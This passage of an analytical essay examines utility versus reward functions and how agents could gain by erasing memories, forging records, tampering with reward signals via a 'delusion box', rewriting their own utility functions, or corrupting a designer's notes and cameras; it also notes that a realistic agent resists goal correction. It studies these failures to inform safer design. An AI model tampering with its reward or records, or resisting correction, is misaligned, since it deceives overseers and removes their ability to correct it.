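Here *h*<sub>1:i</sub> is the first *i* actions and percepts. Partway through a run, a reward maximiser counts only future rewards, while a utility maximiser counts past rewards as well. The two totals differ by the reward already received, which no policy can change, so both agents choose the same policies.

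Theorem 2 goes from utility to reward. Pick any comparison policy π′, and let *Ū*(*h*) be the expected utility if the agent follows π′ from *h* onwards, with *Ū* set to 0 before the first step. The reward for each step is the change in that expectation:

$$R_U(h_{1:i}) = \bar U(h_{1:i}) - \bar U(h_{1:i-1})$$

The sum of these rewards adds every intermediate value once and subtracts it once, so only the last value remains. The agent has no actions left by then, so the choice of π′ makes no difference.

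For example, suppose the agent stays in w1 or moves to w2, then waits or erases its memory. The utility function counts the killing whether or not the agent remembers it. The table shows the two rewards for each plan under two comparison policies.

| Plan | Utility | Rewards if π′ waits | Rewards if π′ erases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, wait | 0 | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Move, wait | −5 | −5, 0 | −6, +1 |
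| Move, erase | −6 | −5, −1 | −6, 0 |

The individual rewards differ, but each pair adds up to the plan's utility.

For an agent that may act forever, Armstrong discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step. By Theorem 3, every bounded reward function still has a matching bounded utility function. For instance, if no reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.9, no world's utility exceeds 10. Going from a utility function to a reward function requires that the effect of the agent's future choices on utility shrink to zero over time, a condition similar to the continuity that Wyeth and Hutter require. Theorem 4 then gives a matching reward function, which divides the change in expected utility at step *i* by γ<sup>i</sup> to cancel the discount.

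Those rewards can grow without limit even if the utility is bounded. Suppose that choosing action *a* at step *i* adds 0.9<sup>i</sup> to utility, which can never add up to more than 9, and that γ is 0.5. If π′ never chooses *a*, the reward for choosing it is (0.9/0.5)<sup>i</sup>, or about 357 at step 10. (The post prints the condition for this the wrong way round. The rewards grow if 0.9 is replaced by any number larger than γ, not smaller.)

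Armstrong's counterexample is a utility function that equals 1 if the agent only ever chooses *a*, and 0 if it ever chooses *b*. An absolute ban on killing has this form, where *b* is killing. If π′ is certain to kill eventually, *Ū* is always 0, so every reward is 0 and the agent gets no guidance. The condition in Theorem 4 fails because an agent that has chosen *a* for a million steps can still make its utility 0 by choosing *b* at the next step.

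However, the failure depends on the choice of π′. With a π′ that never kills, the expected utility before the first step is 1. Starting *Ū* at 1 instead of 0 lowers the first reward by the same amount whatever the agent does. The formula then gives a reward of −1/γ<sup>i</sup> for a first killing at step *i* and 0 for everything else. After discounting, the penalty is the same whenever the killing happens, as the ban requires. So this utility function does have a matching reward function, but one with unbounded penalties. With γ at 0.5, the penalty before discounting is 2 for a first killing at step 1 and 1,024 for one at step 10.

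The equivalence also requires the agent to calculate every expected value exactly, which no real agent can do. Armstrong thinks that, in practice, utility functions are most useful when a designer knows which outcomes are ideal, and reward functions when the designer knows the best local moves.

### If a world is only a present state

Now suppose a world is only the final state, including who is alive, how much charge the battery has and what the agent remembers. An agent that begins in w2 and spends a unit of charge on something harmless has a total reward of 9. An agent that moves from w1 to w2 and erases its memory has a total reward of 10 − 15 − 1 = −6. If both end with blank memories, they end in the same world-state, and under Theorem 1 that state would need a utility of both 9 and −6.

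Choosing a different number doesn't help. Suppose the agent can travel in either direction between w1 and w2 and always ends with a blank memory. It should stay where it starts, so w2 must rank above w1 if it starts in w2, and below w1 if it starts in w1. The commenter who raised the two-world case saw this problem and suggested that the utility function would also have to depend on the agent's current state.

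Theorem 2 still works because its reward function takes the full history as input, and the history determines the probability of each final state whether or not the agent remembers the history. Suppose the utility function ranks the final state and subtracts 15 only if the agent remembers the killing. If π′ waits, the formula gives a reward of −5 for moving and 9 − (−5) = +14 for erasing.

So the matching reward function gives the agent a reward of 14 for wiping its memory. This agent would kill everyone and then forget it, whereas the commenter expected an agent with a reward function to act correctly. Armstrong doesn't work through this case, but it follows from his formula. Erasure has to be the agent's last act, because his policies take the full history as input and an agent with a blank memory could not keep following one.

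### Five ways to rank the same plans

The next table gives the utility of three plans under five models. All five models use the same numbers for w1, w2, the killing and the erasure.

| What the utility function ranks | Stay | Move | Move and erase | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External state only | 0 | 10 | 9 | Move |
| Present state, including memory of the move | 0 | −5 | 9 | Move and erase |
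| Whole world-history | 0 | −5 | −6 | Stay |
| Remembered history, with memory outside the world | 0 | −5 | Not available | Stay |
| Remembered history, with erasable memory | 0 | −5 | 9 | Move and erase |

An agent that ranks only the external state kills everyone, because its utility doesn't depend on how it reached w2. Its utility doesn't depend on its memory either, so erasing that memory would only waste a unit of charge. The agent therefore carries out only the first half of the plan in the original comment.

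If memory is part of the state, the −15 applies to the stored record of the killing, though the designer may have meant it as a penalty for the killing itself. An agent that remembers the killing has a utility of 10 − 15 = −5. If the record is erased, the penalty no longer applies, and the agent's utility is 10 − 1 = 9.

The world-history contains the killing whether or not the agent remembers it. Erasing the memory leaves the −5 in place and lowers utility by another 1. Moving the memory to a protected place or to a slip of paper on the table would not change the numbers in this row.

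The last two rows use the same utility function, computed from what the agent remembers, and differ only in where the memory is. When the memory is outside the world, it always matches the true history. Even pressing a button marked "erase" would only add an entry, as in AIXI's equation. When the agent can alter the memory, the function favours killing and then forgetting it. The memory's location therefore affects which actions a memory-based utility function favours, but makes no difference to a function that ranks the whole world-history.

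The rows in which the agent erases its memory have identical numbers, but a fourth plan separates them. Suppose the agent can stay in w1 and, for the same cost of 1, write itself a false memory of having always lived in w2. If utility ranks the present state, the result is −1, because the world outside is still w1. If utility depends only on what the agent remembers, the result is 9, and the agent can get as much from the forgery as from the killing. (This assumes that it still remembers the charge it spent. If it forgot that too, the result would be 10.)

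### Costs, failures and blank memories

Let *g* be the utility an agent gains from being in w2, *p* the penalty for having the memory, and *c* the utility lost by erasing it. If erasing the memory removes the penalty, staying in w1 is worth 0, moving to w2 and keeping the memory is worth *g* − *p*, and moving and erasing it is worth *g* − *c*. An agent in w1 will plan to move and erase if *c* is smaller than both *g* and *p*. An agent already in w2 with the memory will erase it if *c* is smaller than *p*. For example, if *g* = 10, *p* = 15 and *c* = 12, moving and erasing is worth −2, so an agent in w1 would stay there. But if it found itself in w2 remembering a killing, it would still erase the memory, because −2 is better than −5.

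Erasure may also fail. If it succeeds with probability *q*, moving and then trying to erase is worth 9 − 15(1 − *q*), which is positive if *q* is above 40%. An agent already in w2 will try if *q* is above about 7%, since it risks only a unit of charge.

Raising the penalty for remembering the killing would deter only an agent that is unsure it can erase the memory. If the memory counted −150, the agent would need to be more than 94% sure of success before acting. An agent certain of success would still get a utility of 9, however large the penalty.

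The table also assumes that the utility function treats an agent with a blank memory as innocent. A designer could instead penalize any agent whose memory doesn't show that it began in w2. Moving and erasing would then have a utility of −6, the same as under a function that ranks the world-history. To avoid the penalty, the agent would have to forge a record, which may be harder than deleting one. But accidental memory loss would lower an innocent agent's utility from 10 to −5, so it would have good reason to keep backups.

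### The argument in the comments

The discussion under Armstrong's post is about which of these functions the agent has. One commenter objected that erasing memory would help only an agent motivated by something like "maximise your belief in what the expected value of U is". The commenter added that such an agent would be beyond saving, because it could simply edit its memory to believe that utility was at its maximum.

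The objection is right about an agent that ranks only the external state and about one that ranks the whole world-history, since both lose a unit by erasing. It also works quite well for an agent that ranks only its own erasable memory, which can stay in w1 and forge a memory of w2. But it overlooks the agent whose utility function ranks the present state with memory included. That agent erases its memory to change the state it cares about, not to make itself believe something.

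The next comment distinguished two versions of w2, one in which the agent started and one that it reached from w1. If they differ only in the agent's memory and the utility function leaves memory out, both must have the same utility. The comment concluded that leaving memory out makes the problem worse. The conclusion holds for an agent that ranks only the external state, which is why such an agent moves. It does not hold for an agent that ranks its remembered history, because the utility function can use that memory even when it lies outside the world. If memory is part of the present state, the two versions differ until the agent erases the memory that distinguishes them.

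Another reply pointed out that utility could depend on the entire history of states instead of the agent's memory of it. This is the world-history model, in which the two versions of w2 differ permanently. The thread ended with thanks for clearing up a misunderstanding.

### Why designers add a record to the state

Ranking whole histories solves the two-world problem but makes a good policy hard to compute. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of giving an agent a goal. Arbitrary functions of everything that happens are among the most general, but an agent usually cannot optimise them in practice. Most learning algorithms require a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the state, action and next state of the latest step.

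*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by David Abel, Will Dabney and colleagues, proves that some goals do not fit this form. In a version of its main example, a robot passes through two rooms, each with a red and a green button, and should press a different colour in each. The state is the room. The good runs are red–green and green–red, and the bad ones are red–red and green–green. Between them, the two good runs contain each combination of room and button once, and so do the two bad runs. The two pairs therefore have the same total reward, so the good runs cannot both earn more than each bad run.

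A more familiar task is to walk across a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state is only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes all four single-direction policies better than every other policy. Abel, Dabney and colleagues also tested small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. Nearly every setting had some sets that no Markov reward could express.

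*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives an efficient algorithm for finding out whether a reward exists for a particular task. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm compares each one with the unacceptable policies that differ from it in a single state. It then searches for reward values that make every acceptable policy better than these, and reports failure if there are none. A shorter version, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, suggests using the algorithm to detect when a state leaves out something the task requires.

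For the robot, the missing information is the colour it pressed in the first room. A designer can split the state "second room" in two, one for arriving after red and one for arriving after green, and reward the opposite colour in each. The reward again depends only on the latest step, because the state now includes the colour the robot pressed first.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out exactly when a goal requires such a record. It assumes that preferences over histories satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so that a utility function *u* exists. The reward for a new step *t* after history *h* can then be *u*(*h* followed by *t*) − *u*(*h*), a difference similar to the one in Armstrong's Theorem 2. But this reward can depend on the whole history, so calculating it may require a complete memory of the past.

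A Markov reward needs one more axiom, which they call *temporal γ-indifference*. For any first step *t* and any two continuations *A* and *B*, it requires that

$$u(tA) - u(tB) = \gamma(t)\,\bigl[\,u(A) - u(B)\,\bigr]$$

where γ(*t*) lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on the continuations. The first step may make the difference between *A* and *B* matter less, but it may not reverse their order. If γ(*t*) may also exceed 1, Bowling and colleagues show that the axiom is equivalent, given the other four, to one that earlier researchers had named "Memoryless".

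A fixed penalty of 15 for killing satisfies the axiom because it appears in both *u*(*tA*) and *u*(*tB*) and cancels. The penalty therefore requires no record of the killing. A problem arises if the killing should change the value of later events. Suppose the agent should hold a memorial in w2 only if it killed the previous population. Let *A* be holding the memorial and *B* not holding it. When *t* is the killing, the left side of the equation must be positive and the bracket on the right must be negative. No permitted value of γ(*t*) makes the two sides equal, so the designer has to add the killing to the state.

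Attitudes to risk can have the same effect. In a case that Bowling and colleagues discuss, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive either 0 or 1 more. If it dislikes variation in its total enough, it should choose the opposite of what it first received, which guarantees a total of 1. Suppose the two random amounts are equally likely and the agent values a policy at its average total minus a multiple of the variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, which is worse than a guaranteed 1 if the multiple is above 2. The agent can reliably choose the opposite amount only if something records what it received first.

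### How small the record can be

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, in *Rewarding Behaviors*, show how to build such records automatically. In their example, a robot should get a reward for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it. The designer writes the goal as a formula about the past, such as "there is coffee now and someone asked for it within the last three steps". Their algorithm labels each ordinary state with just enough history to determine whether the formula is true. Standard methods can then find the best policy for the labelled states.

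The label is often much shorter than the history. A single bit can record whether the agent has ever killed. It changes to 1 at the first killing and stays there, so updating it requires only its previous value and whether the agent is killing now. The coffee formula needs a slightly longer label, because the label has to show how recently someone made a request.

A *reward machine* works in a similar way. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes it as a small machine with a finite set of states, a starting state, a rule for moving between states when certain events happen, and a rule that gives a reward for each event. Two states would be enough to track the killing, "no killing so far" and "killing", and the machine could never return from the second to the first. If the agent can see the machine's state as well as its surroundings,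 the task can again become Markovian.

An agent's goal can depend on a record that the agent cannot access. In Subramani and colleagues' comparison, every policy depends only on the environment's current state, even when a reward machine scores the run. The agent in w2 could be subject to a rule about memorials without being able to find out whether it applies.

### Records the agent can reach

Bacchus and colleagues add labels to the states without changing the robot's actions. A label changes only as a result of the ordinary states the robot passes through, and no action lets the robot rewrite one directly. If the designer of the agent in w2 adds the one-bit record of killing in this way, the bit stays at 1 even if the agent erases all its own memories. The three plans are then worth 0, −5 and −6, the same as under a function that ranks the whole world-history, although this utility function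 ranks only the final labelled state.

State-based utility therefore doesn't have to reward forgetting. It can do so when the part of the state that records the past can change without the past being different. A designer can bring the problem back by accident. If the reward machine had a rule that returned it to "no killing so far" whenever the agent's memory went blank, moving and erasing would again be worth 9.

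Models can include different kinds of record in the "state". In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the state combines the physical state with a "preference memory", which carries the part of the past that affects the agent's preferences. *Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes* (2026) instead adds the memory a controller uses to choose actions. That memory affects neither the physical reward nor how the physical state responds to a given action. An agent could clear it without directly gaining or losing reward, as in the table row that ranks only the external state.

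In a real system, something physical has to store the record. Bowling and colleagues allow for goals that belong to a designer, who may observe more than the agent does and sends it rewards based on those observations. The designer's notes then serve as the label. They are safer than the agent's own memory, but the agent can still corrupt them if it can reach the designer's computer or mislead the designer's cameras. Engineers can make such tampering less likely, but they cannot rule it out by assumption, as a model can. With the numbers used here, an agent whose penalty depends on those notes would still kill everyone if it had more than a 40% chance of altering them.

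The utility function determines whether other traces of the killing, such as graves, deter the agent. If the penalty applies only to the agent's memory, the agent can erase that memory and leave the graves. Suppose instead that the penalty applies as long as any trace remains, and that removing each trace lowers the agent's utility by 1. With nine traces, including its memory, the agent can remove them all and finish with a utility of 1, so it still prefers killing to staying in w1. With eleven, it would finish with −1, so it stays.

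A complete description of the present can still omit the past, because some worlds lose every trace of it. In the Game of Life, a live cell with no live neighbours dies at the next step. If it was the only live cell, the grid is then identical to one that was always empty. A utility function that ranks only the present grid must assign both cases the same utility.

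## Is the erasing agent better off or only deceived?

Two of the five utility functions in the last section assign a utility of 9 to an agent killing everyone and then forgetting it. Whether that 9 is a real gain depends on why the function includes the agent's memory.

Destroying a record of the past can solve a problem or only hide it. A woman who has nightmares about an accident takes a drug that removes her memory of it. She wanted to be free of the memory, and now she is. A night watchman is employed to prevent break-ins, and his employer judges him by how many are recorded in his logbook. If he tears out pages, the recorded number falls, but the number of actual break-ins stays the same.

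An agent can be like the woman, with a utility function that ranks the absence of a memory for its own sake, or like the watchman, with a function that was meant by its designer to track events but gets its information about them from memory. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) helps separate the two cases by distinguishing *inner reward* from *observed reward*. In chess, a judge looks at the board and gives an inner reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The agent receives only the observed reward, which its own tampering may have changed. If it has rigged its sensor to always report 1, it observes a reward of 1 even after a loss.

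The same comparison works for memory. If the designer wanted to penalise the killing, someone who knows the full history would score moving and erasing at −6, while the agent, relying on its memory, would score it at 9. The difference of 15 is the penalty the agent has hidden. If the designer wanted to penalise the memory itself, 9 is the right score. The agent could run the same program and take the same actions in both cases, so only the designer's intention distinguishes them.

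*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses *wireheading* to mean tampering with how reward is measured. The name comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres stimulated themselves instead of looking for food. According to the paper, better-specified goals can close ordinary loopholes, but preventing wireheading requires a design in which the agent cannot control its reward signal. In the watchman's case, the camera would have to be out of his reach.

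### The delusion box

An agent can also tamper with evidence before it enters memory. Ring and Orseau model this by dividing the environment into an inner environment, which produces observations, and a *delusion box*, which can change them before they reach the agent. The agent programs the box as part of each action. At first, the box passes observations through unchanged.

"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines which of four agents modelled on AIXI would use a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations, once the agents were confident enough that the box existed. The paper gives arguments rather than full proofs.

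- The *reward-seeking agent* sets its reward to 1, the maximum. If it expects an average reward of *r* without the box, it uses the box at the latest when its probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). With *r* at 0.5, that is two-thirds.
- The *goal-seeking agent* gets its utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. If three fake observations would show success and the real task takes ten steps, it uses the box once its probability exceeds 1/128.
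- The *prediction-seeking agent* programs the box to output a sequence it can predict.
- The *knowledge-seeking agent* does not use the box consistently, because it learns nothing about the inner environment from an output it wrote itself.

The reward-seeking agent has to replace only its reward, so it can still see everything else, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations and can then no longer see the world. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a similar difference, in which the incentive to tamper is stronger when the agent and its reward function use different observations, because the agent then loses no information by tampering.

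None of these agents has to be mistaken about what it did, because its history includes every instruction it gave the box. Its utility function does not depend on those instructions. The box can change only future observations, so an agent that has already seen itself kill everyone keeps that observation. But it could have programmed the box beforehand to hide the killing. Perfect memory therefore does not protect a utility function from the box if that function depends only on observations.

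Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code as well. An agent that can give itself the maximum reward forever can gain nothing except more time. In their simple case, the only other program the agent could become is a "simpleton" that always sets the reward to 0. The best reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code.

Trained programs can strongly favour tampering over solving a task. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested programs on a grid puzzle called DoorKey, using a bounded reward modelled on the way a body keeps itself in balance. Programs with a tampering action solved the puzzle in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a further test with a small penalty for each use of the action, they solved it in 3 of 20 runs, compared with 20 of 20 without the action. These programs tampered with reward rather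 than memory, so the results support only part of the comparison with erasure.

A reward that depends on the agent's full history can remove the incentive. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* shows that such a reward exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. In one example, a robot meant to collect diamonds gets its reward only if it steps up, steps right and then stops. But a designer who knows the right steps could program the robot to take them without using a reward.

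### Utility computed from a model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposes a more practical remedy, which he illustrates with his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. He bases that judgement on his mental model of the world, not on what he sees at the moment. Watching a film doesn't change his view of the dogs, because he knows the film is make-believe.

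His agent works in two steps. It finds *q*, the most probable model of the environment given its history *h*, and then computes its utility from what the model implies about the world:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)$$

Here *z* is a possible sequence of the model's internal states, which may include things the agent has never observed directly. Each sequence counts in proportion to its probability.

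In one of Hibbard's two examples, a variable in the environment is randomly set to on or off every fourth step and keeps that value until the next change. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next value, and it can overwrite its own observations. If it leaves its observations alone, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it keeps overwriting them, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5, so it chooses to leave them alone.

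Hibbard supports the proposal with examples but no general proof. The designer must also describe what the agent should care about, such as John Smith's health, well enough for the agent to find it in a model it has yet to learn. If the world is deterministic, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything, so it has no reason to avoid the box.

The proposal still relies on an intact record, because both the model and the utility are functions of *h*, which includes the agent's actions as well as its observations. Hibbard explains that if the utility ignored actions, the agent could not account for having blocked its own view. The delusion box fails to fool this agent because the agent remembers switching it on.

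Suppose, however, that *h* is on a disk and the agent in w2 deletes every entry about the killing and the deletion. From the remaining entries, its model might assign a 10% probability to a past killing. Its utility would then be 10 − 1 − (0.1 × 15) = 7.5, up from −5, although the past is the same. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard warns that errors in the model cause errors in the utility, and recommends that the agent recompute both as its history grows, which assumes that the history is never erased.

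In Hibbard's equations, the agent would not choose to delete the entries, because it evaluates each plan with a history that includes the deletion and everything before it, which gives −6. It would delete them only if it evaluated the plan with the record it would have afterwards.

### Present and future utility functions

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan et al., 2016) studies the same choice for an agent that can replace its own utility function. In the paper's example, an agent that plays chess by typing its moves discovers a bug that lets it type a command to change its utility function to one that always gives 1. Whether the agent types the command depends on how it evaluates the future.

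A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions, even after a modification. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function but predicts that its modified policy will choose its actions.

Suppose that, by its present utility function, the chess agent averages 0.8 per move if it plays properly and would average 0.1 if it stopped caring about the game.

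| Agent | Score per move without the command | Score per move with the command | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 | 1 | Types the command |
| Ignorant | 0.8 | 0.8 | Is indifferent |
| Realistic | 0.8 | 0.1 | Plays chess |

Everitt and colleagues prove that always choosing the constant function is an optimal policy for a hedonistic agent after any history. With a discount factor of γ, this policy has a value of 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. They also prove that self-modification doesn't change the value of a policy for an ignorant agent, so the agent may damage itself by accident.

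The theorem about realistic agents assumes that neither the initial utility function nor the agent's predictions of its percepts depend on its past modifications. If the agent's initial policy is optimal, then in the situations the agent actually reaches, every policy it later adopts chooses actions that are just as good by its initial utility function. Hibbard had already proved that an agent that would modify itself only for a strict improvement will not modify itself. The newer theorem also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

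The theorem doesn't rule out a realistic agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins, because that would change the agent's percepts and not its utility function. A realistic agent will also resist designers who want to correct a mistake in its goal. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) shows that the result no longer applies to agents that aren't perfectly rational. An agent that doesn't always choose the best action may prefer to modify itself, and as a result lose a significant part of the value it could have achieved.

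### What the agent knows now and what it will recall

Everitt and colleagues let their agents change their own goals and policies but not their memories, so every later policy in their model still receives the full history. Their theorems therefore do not cover changes to memory, although one can extend the distinction to them.

An agent that judges a plan by what it will remember afterwards corresponds to the hedonistic agent. It assigns 9 to the plan of moving to w2 and erasing the memory, because its future memory will contain no record of the killing. An agent that judges the plan by what it knows now assigns it −6, because it knows while planning that the killing will have happened. Both agents can use the same memory-based utility function, and they differ only in whether they apply it to their future memory or to their present memory plus the events they expect.

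An agent that judges outcomes by its present knowledge must also predict what it will forget. The robot that takes a coin beside a magnet uses its present knowledge but assumes it will still have that knowledge at the doors, so it corresponds to the ignorant agent. The counterpart of a realistic agent judges the outcome by what it knows now and predicts that it will act on whatever memory is left. It leaves the coin, and it also refuses to kill and forget.

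This protects the agent only while its memory is accurate. If an accident erases its memory of a killing, it will judge later plans by the record that remains. It may then score its situation at 10 and see no reason to investigate.

### When beliefs are part of the goal

The woman with the nightmares is not trying to track events, so her case needs a different model. If she objects to believing that the accident happened, rather than to the memory itself, removing the memory may not help, because she may notice the gap and infer the accident from it.

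*Selective Memory of a Psychological Agent* (Hagenbach and Koessler, 2021) models an agent whose utility *u*(*a*, θ, ν) depends on its action *a*, the true state of the world θ, and its belief ν about that state. In one example, a person who eats meat feels guiltier the worse they believe the animals lived, regardless of how the animals actually lived. The agent consists of two selves with the same preferences. The earlier self learns a fact and either keeps it, perhaps by writing a note, or lets itself forget it. The later self finds either the fact or no record of it, then forms a belief and acts.

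Suppose the fact is equally likely to be worth 0, 5 or 10, and the agent's utility equals what the later self expects the fact to be worth. If the earlier self always left a blank, the later self would read it as 5, the average. The following steps then lead to full memory:

1. An earlier self that learns 10 keeps it, because 10 is better than 5.
2. A blank now means 0 or 5, so the later self reads it as 2.5.
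3. An earlier self that learns 5 keeps it too, because 5 is better than 2.5.
4. Only 0 is left, so the later self reads a blank as 0.

Economists call this *unravelling*. The agent can still erase a 0, but it gains nothing, because it will believe the worst anyway.

The argument works only if the later self knows the possible facts and their probabilities and works out what the earlier self would have erased. The earlier self must always learn the fact and be able to keep it without penalty. A memory may be missing but never false. The agent must also always prefer to believe that the value is higher.

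Hagenbach and Koessler prove that full memory is possible for several broad classes of utility function, including those that add the value of a belief to the value of the outcome. Full memory requires a way of interpreting a blank in memory under which no earlier self would gain by erasing. Such an interpretation may not exist for an agent that dislikes believing the truth, whatever it is. Suppose one of two facts is true, and the agent's utility is minus the probability it gives to the true one. Remembering which fact is true gives it −1. If it interprets a blank as meaning that the two facts are equally likely, forgetting gives it −½, whichever fact is true.

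The penalty of 15 in w2 could apply to the agent's belief that it killed everyone instead of to the stored memory. If the agent finds a blank in its memory and assigns probability *p* to having killed everyone, its utility is 9 − 15*p*. If an innocent agent would always have kept a record of starting in w2, the blank proves the killing, and killing and forgetting is worth −6. But if innocent agents often lose their records, *p* may be below 60%, which again makes killing and forgetting better than staying in w1.

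### Accidents and unsuspecting selves

The last possibility is an example of a general result. Hagenbach and Koessler show that if memories sometimes fail by accident, an agent that cares enough about its beliefs always chooses to forget something. Suppose half of all facts worth 0, 5 or 10 are forgotten by accident. If the earlier self also erases every 0 that would have survived, the later self expects a blank to be worth 3.75. That is better than remembering a 0 but worse than remembering a 5, so the agent erases only the 0s. In their version with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent whose memory fails a quarter of the time erases every fact worth less than 1/3.

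Erasing the 0s leaves the agent's average utility at 5. The later self allows for erasure, so its beliefs are correct on average. An agent that accidentally loses its memory of a 10 estimates its utility at 3.75, whereas it would have estimated 5 if it never erased anything on purpose.

If the later self doesn't suspect erasure, it reads every blank as 5, so an earlier self gains 5 by erasing a 0 that would have survived. That happens in one case in six, so the average utility rises from 5 to about 5.8, entirely because of a false belief. Some suspicion reduces the gain without removing it. If half of all memories fail, a later self that gave deliberate erasure half the weight it should would read a blank as about 4.3. *Selective Memory Equilibrium* cites several studies that found people partly or completely unaware of their memory biases, so humans could realistically make this mistake.

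An agent can be deceived and still be better off by its own utility function. In another of Hagenbach and Koessler's examples, the agent cares about its moral self-image. Its generosity is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Doing a good deed lowers its utility by 1/3 and raises it by an amount equal to its generosity. The agent also gets utility equal to a third of the generosity it believes it has.

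An agent that learns and remembers that its generosity is 0.3 does no good deed and gets a utility of 0.1. If it forgets and its later self suspects nothing, it believes its generosity is 0.5 and does the deed. It loses about 0.03 on the deed but gains more than that from its improved self-image, so its total utility is about 0.13. If its generosity were 0.1, it would lose too much on the deed, so it would remember. It erases only values between 1/4 and 1/2.

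An agent can gain without deceiving itself if it can commit to not knowing a fact before it learns it. Suppose the fact is equally likely to be 0, 5 or 10, and believing these values gives utilities of 0, 8 and 10, so bad news lowers utility more than good news raises it. Remembering everything gives an average of 6, while never knowing gives 8, since the agent then correctly expects 5. But an earlier self that has already learned 10 would rather remember it. Forgetting would then imply that the fact was 0 or 5, so a self that learned 5 would remember it too, and the average would return to 6. Hagenbach and Koessler therefore distinguish choosing what to learn from choosing what to remember. Such an agent should avoid learning the fact, because it can't trust itself to forget it.

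### When the agent can write false memories

Unravelling also fails if the earlier self can write any memory it likes. If the later self believed a note that read "10", an earlier self that had learned 0 or 5 would write one too. Every earlier self would write whichever note led to the highest belief, so the later self learns nothing from notes and always believes 5. A later self that takes notes at face value believes 10 every time. The later self might catch some forgeries by checking for actions it would never have taken, but a note about a fact need not mention any such actions.

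A more limited ability to forge memories can make erasure useless. *Motivated False Memory* (Chew, Huang and Zhao, 2018) considers a person who receives bad news, good news or no news about their ability. The person can forget bad news or, if they received no news, invent good news. In the basic model, they can't turn bad news directly into good news.

Suppose a person is equally likely to get bad news, no news or good news about their ability, which is worth 0, 5 or 10 respectively. If people with no news always invent good news, a later self that knows this and remembers good news will value the ability at 7.5, the average of 5 and 10. Only people who got bad news can then end up remembering no news, so a later self that remembers none will value the ability at 0. Forgetting bad news therefore doesn't raise that estimate.

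Chew and colleagues also looked for both kinds of error in an experiment with 1,143 participants in Singapore and Beijing. The participants took an intelligence test and, several months later, saw six questions with the correct answers, four from the test and two new. They earned money for correctly recalling how they had done on a question and lost money for recalling it wrongly. They tended to forget their failures and to remember successes that had never happened, including on questions that had not been on the test.

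## When does forgetting help an agent that places no value on its memory?

The agents discussed so far gained from forgetting mainly because their utility functions depended on what they remembered or believed. A delivery robot that cares only whether parcels arrive has no such reason to forget, but it can still gain from forgetting if that changes what it or someone else does next.

### Why a memory cannot hurt an agent that can ignore it

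In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a short proof and reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s. The same proof works for memory. Suppose an agent has to choose an action *a*, and its memory holds *m* with probability *P*(*m*). Let *U*(*a* | *m*) be the expected utility of *a* when the memory holds *m*. Then

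$$\sum_m P(m)\,\max_a U(a\mid m)\;\ge\;\max_a \sum_m P(m)\,U(a\mid m)$$

On the left, the agent keeps its memory and takes the best action for each possible content. On the right, it erases the memory first and must take the same action whatever the memory held. For each *m*, the best action is at least as good as that single action, so the average on the left is at least as high. The two sides are equal only if one action is best for every *m* the agent might have. For the robot that has seen which of two doors hides a prize worth 1, the left side is 1 and the right side is ½.

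More simply, an agent with a memory can follow any plan that an agent without one can follow, because it can keep the memory and ignore it. This also covers plans with many steps or random choices. It relies on four assumptions:

- **The memory is free.** Storing it costs nothing, and consulting it doesn't change the world. Skyrms mentions a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure.
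- **It is private.** Nobody else acts differently because the agent remembers.
- **It is absent from the utility function.** Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader who would enjoy a crime novel for its suspense, but would rather read a biography after learning who the villain is. Like the agents whose utility depends on belief, this reader could gain by forgetting.
- **The agent's goals stay fixed, and it will use the memory well.** Skyrms imagines a "compulsive loser" who draws the right conclusions from new information and then takes the worst available action.

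### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives a standard example of how forgetting can leave an agent worse off. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), and the second takes him home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same to him, and once he is driving he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

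With a memory, he would pass the first exit, take the second and get 4. Without one, he has to follow the same rule at both. Always exiting gives 0 and never exiting gives 1. If he exits with probability *q* each time, his expected payoff is

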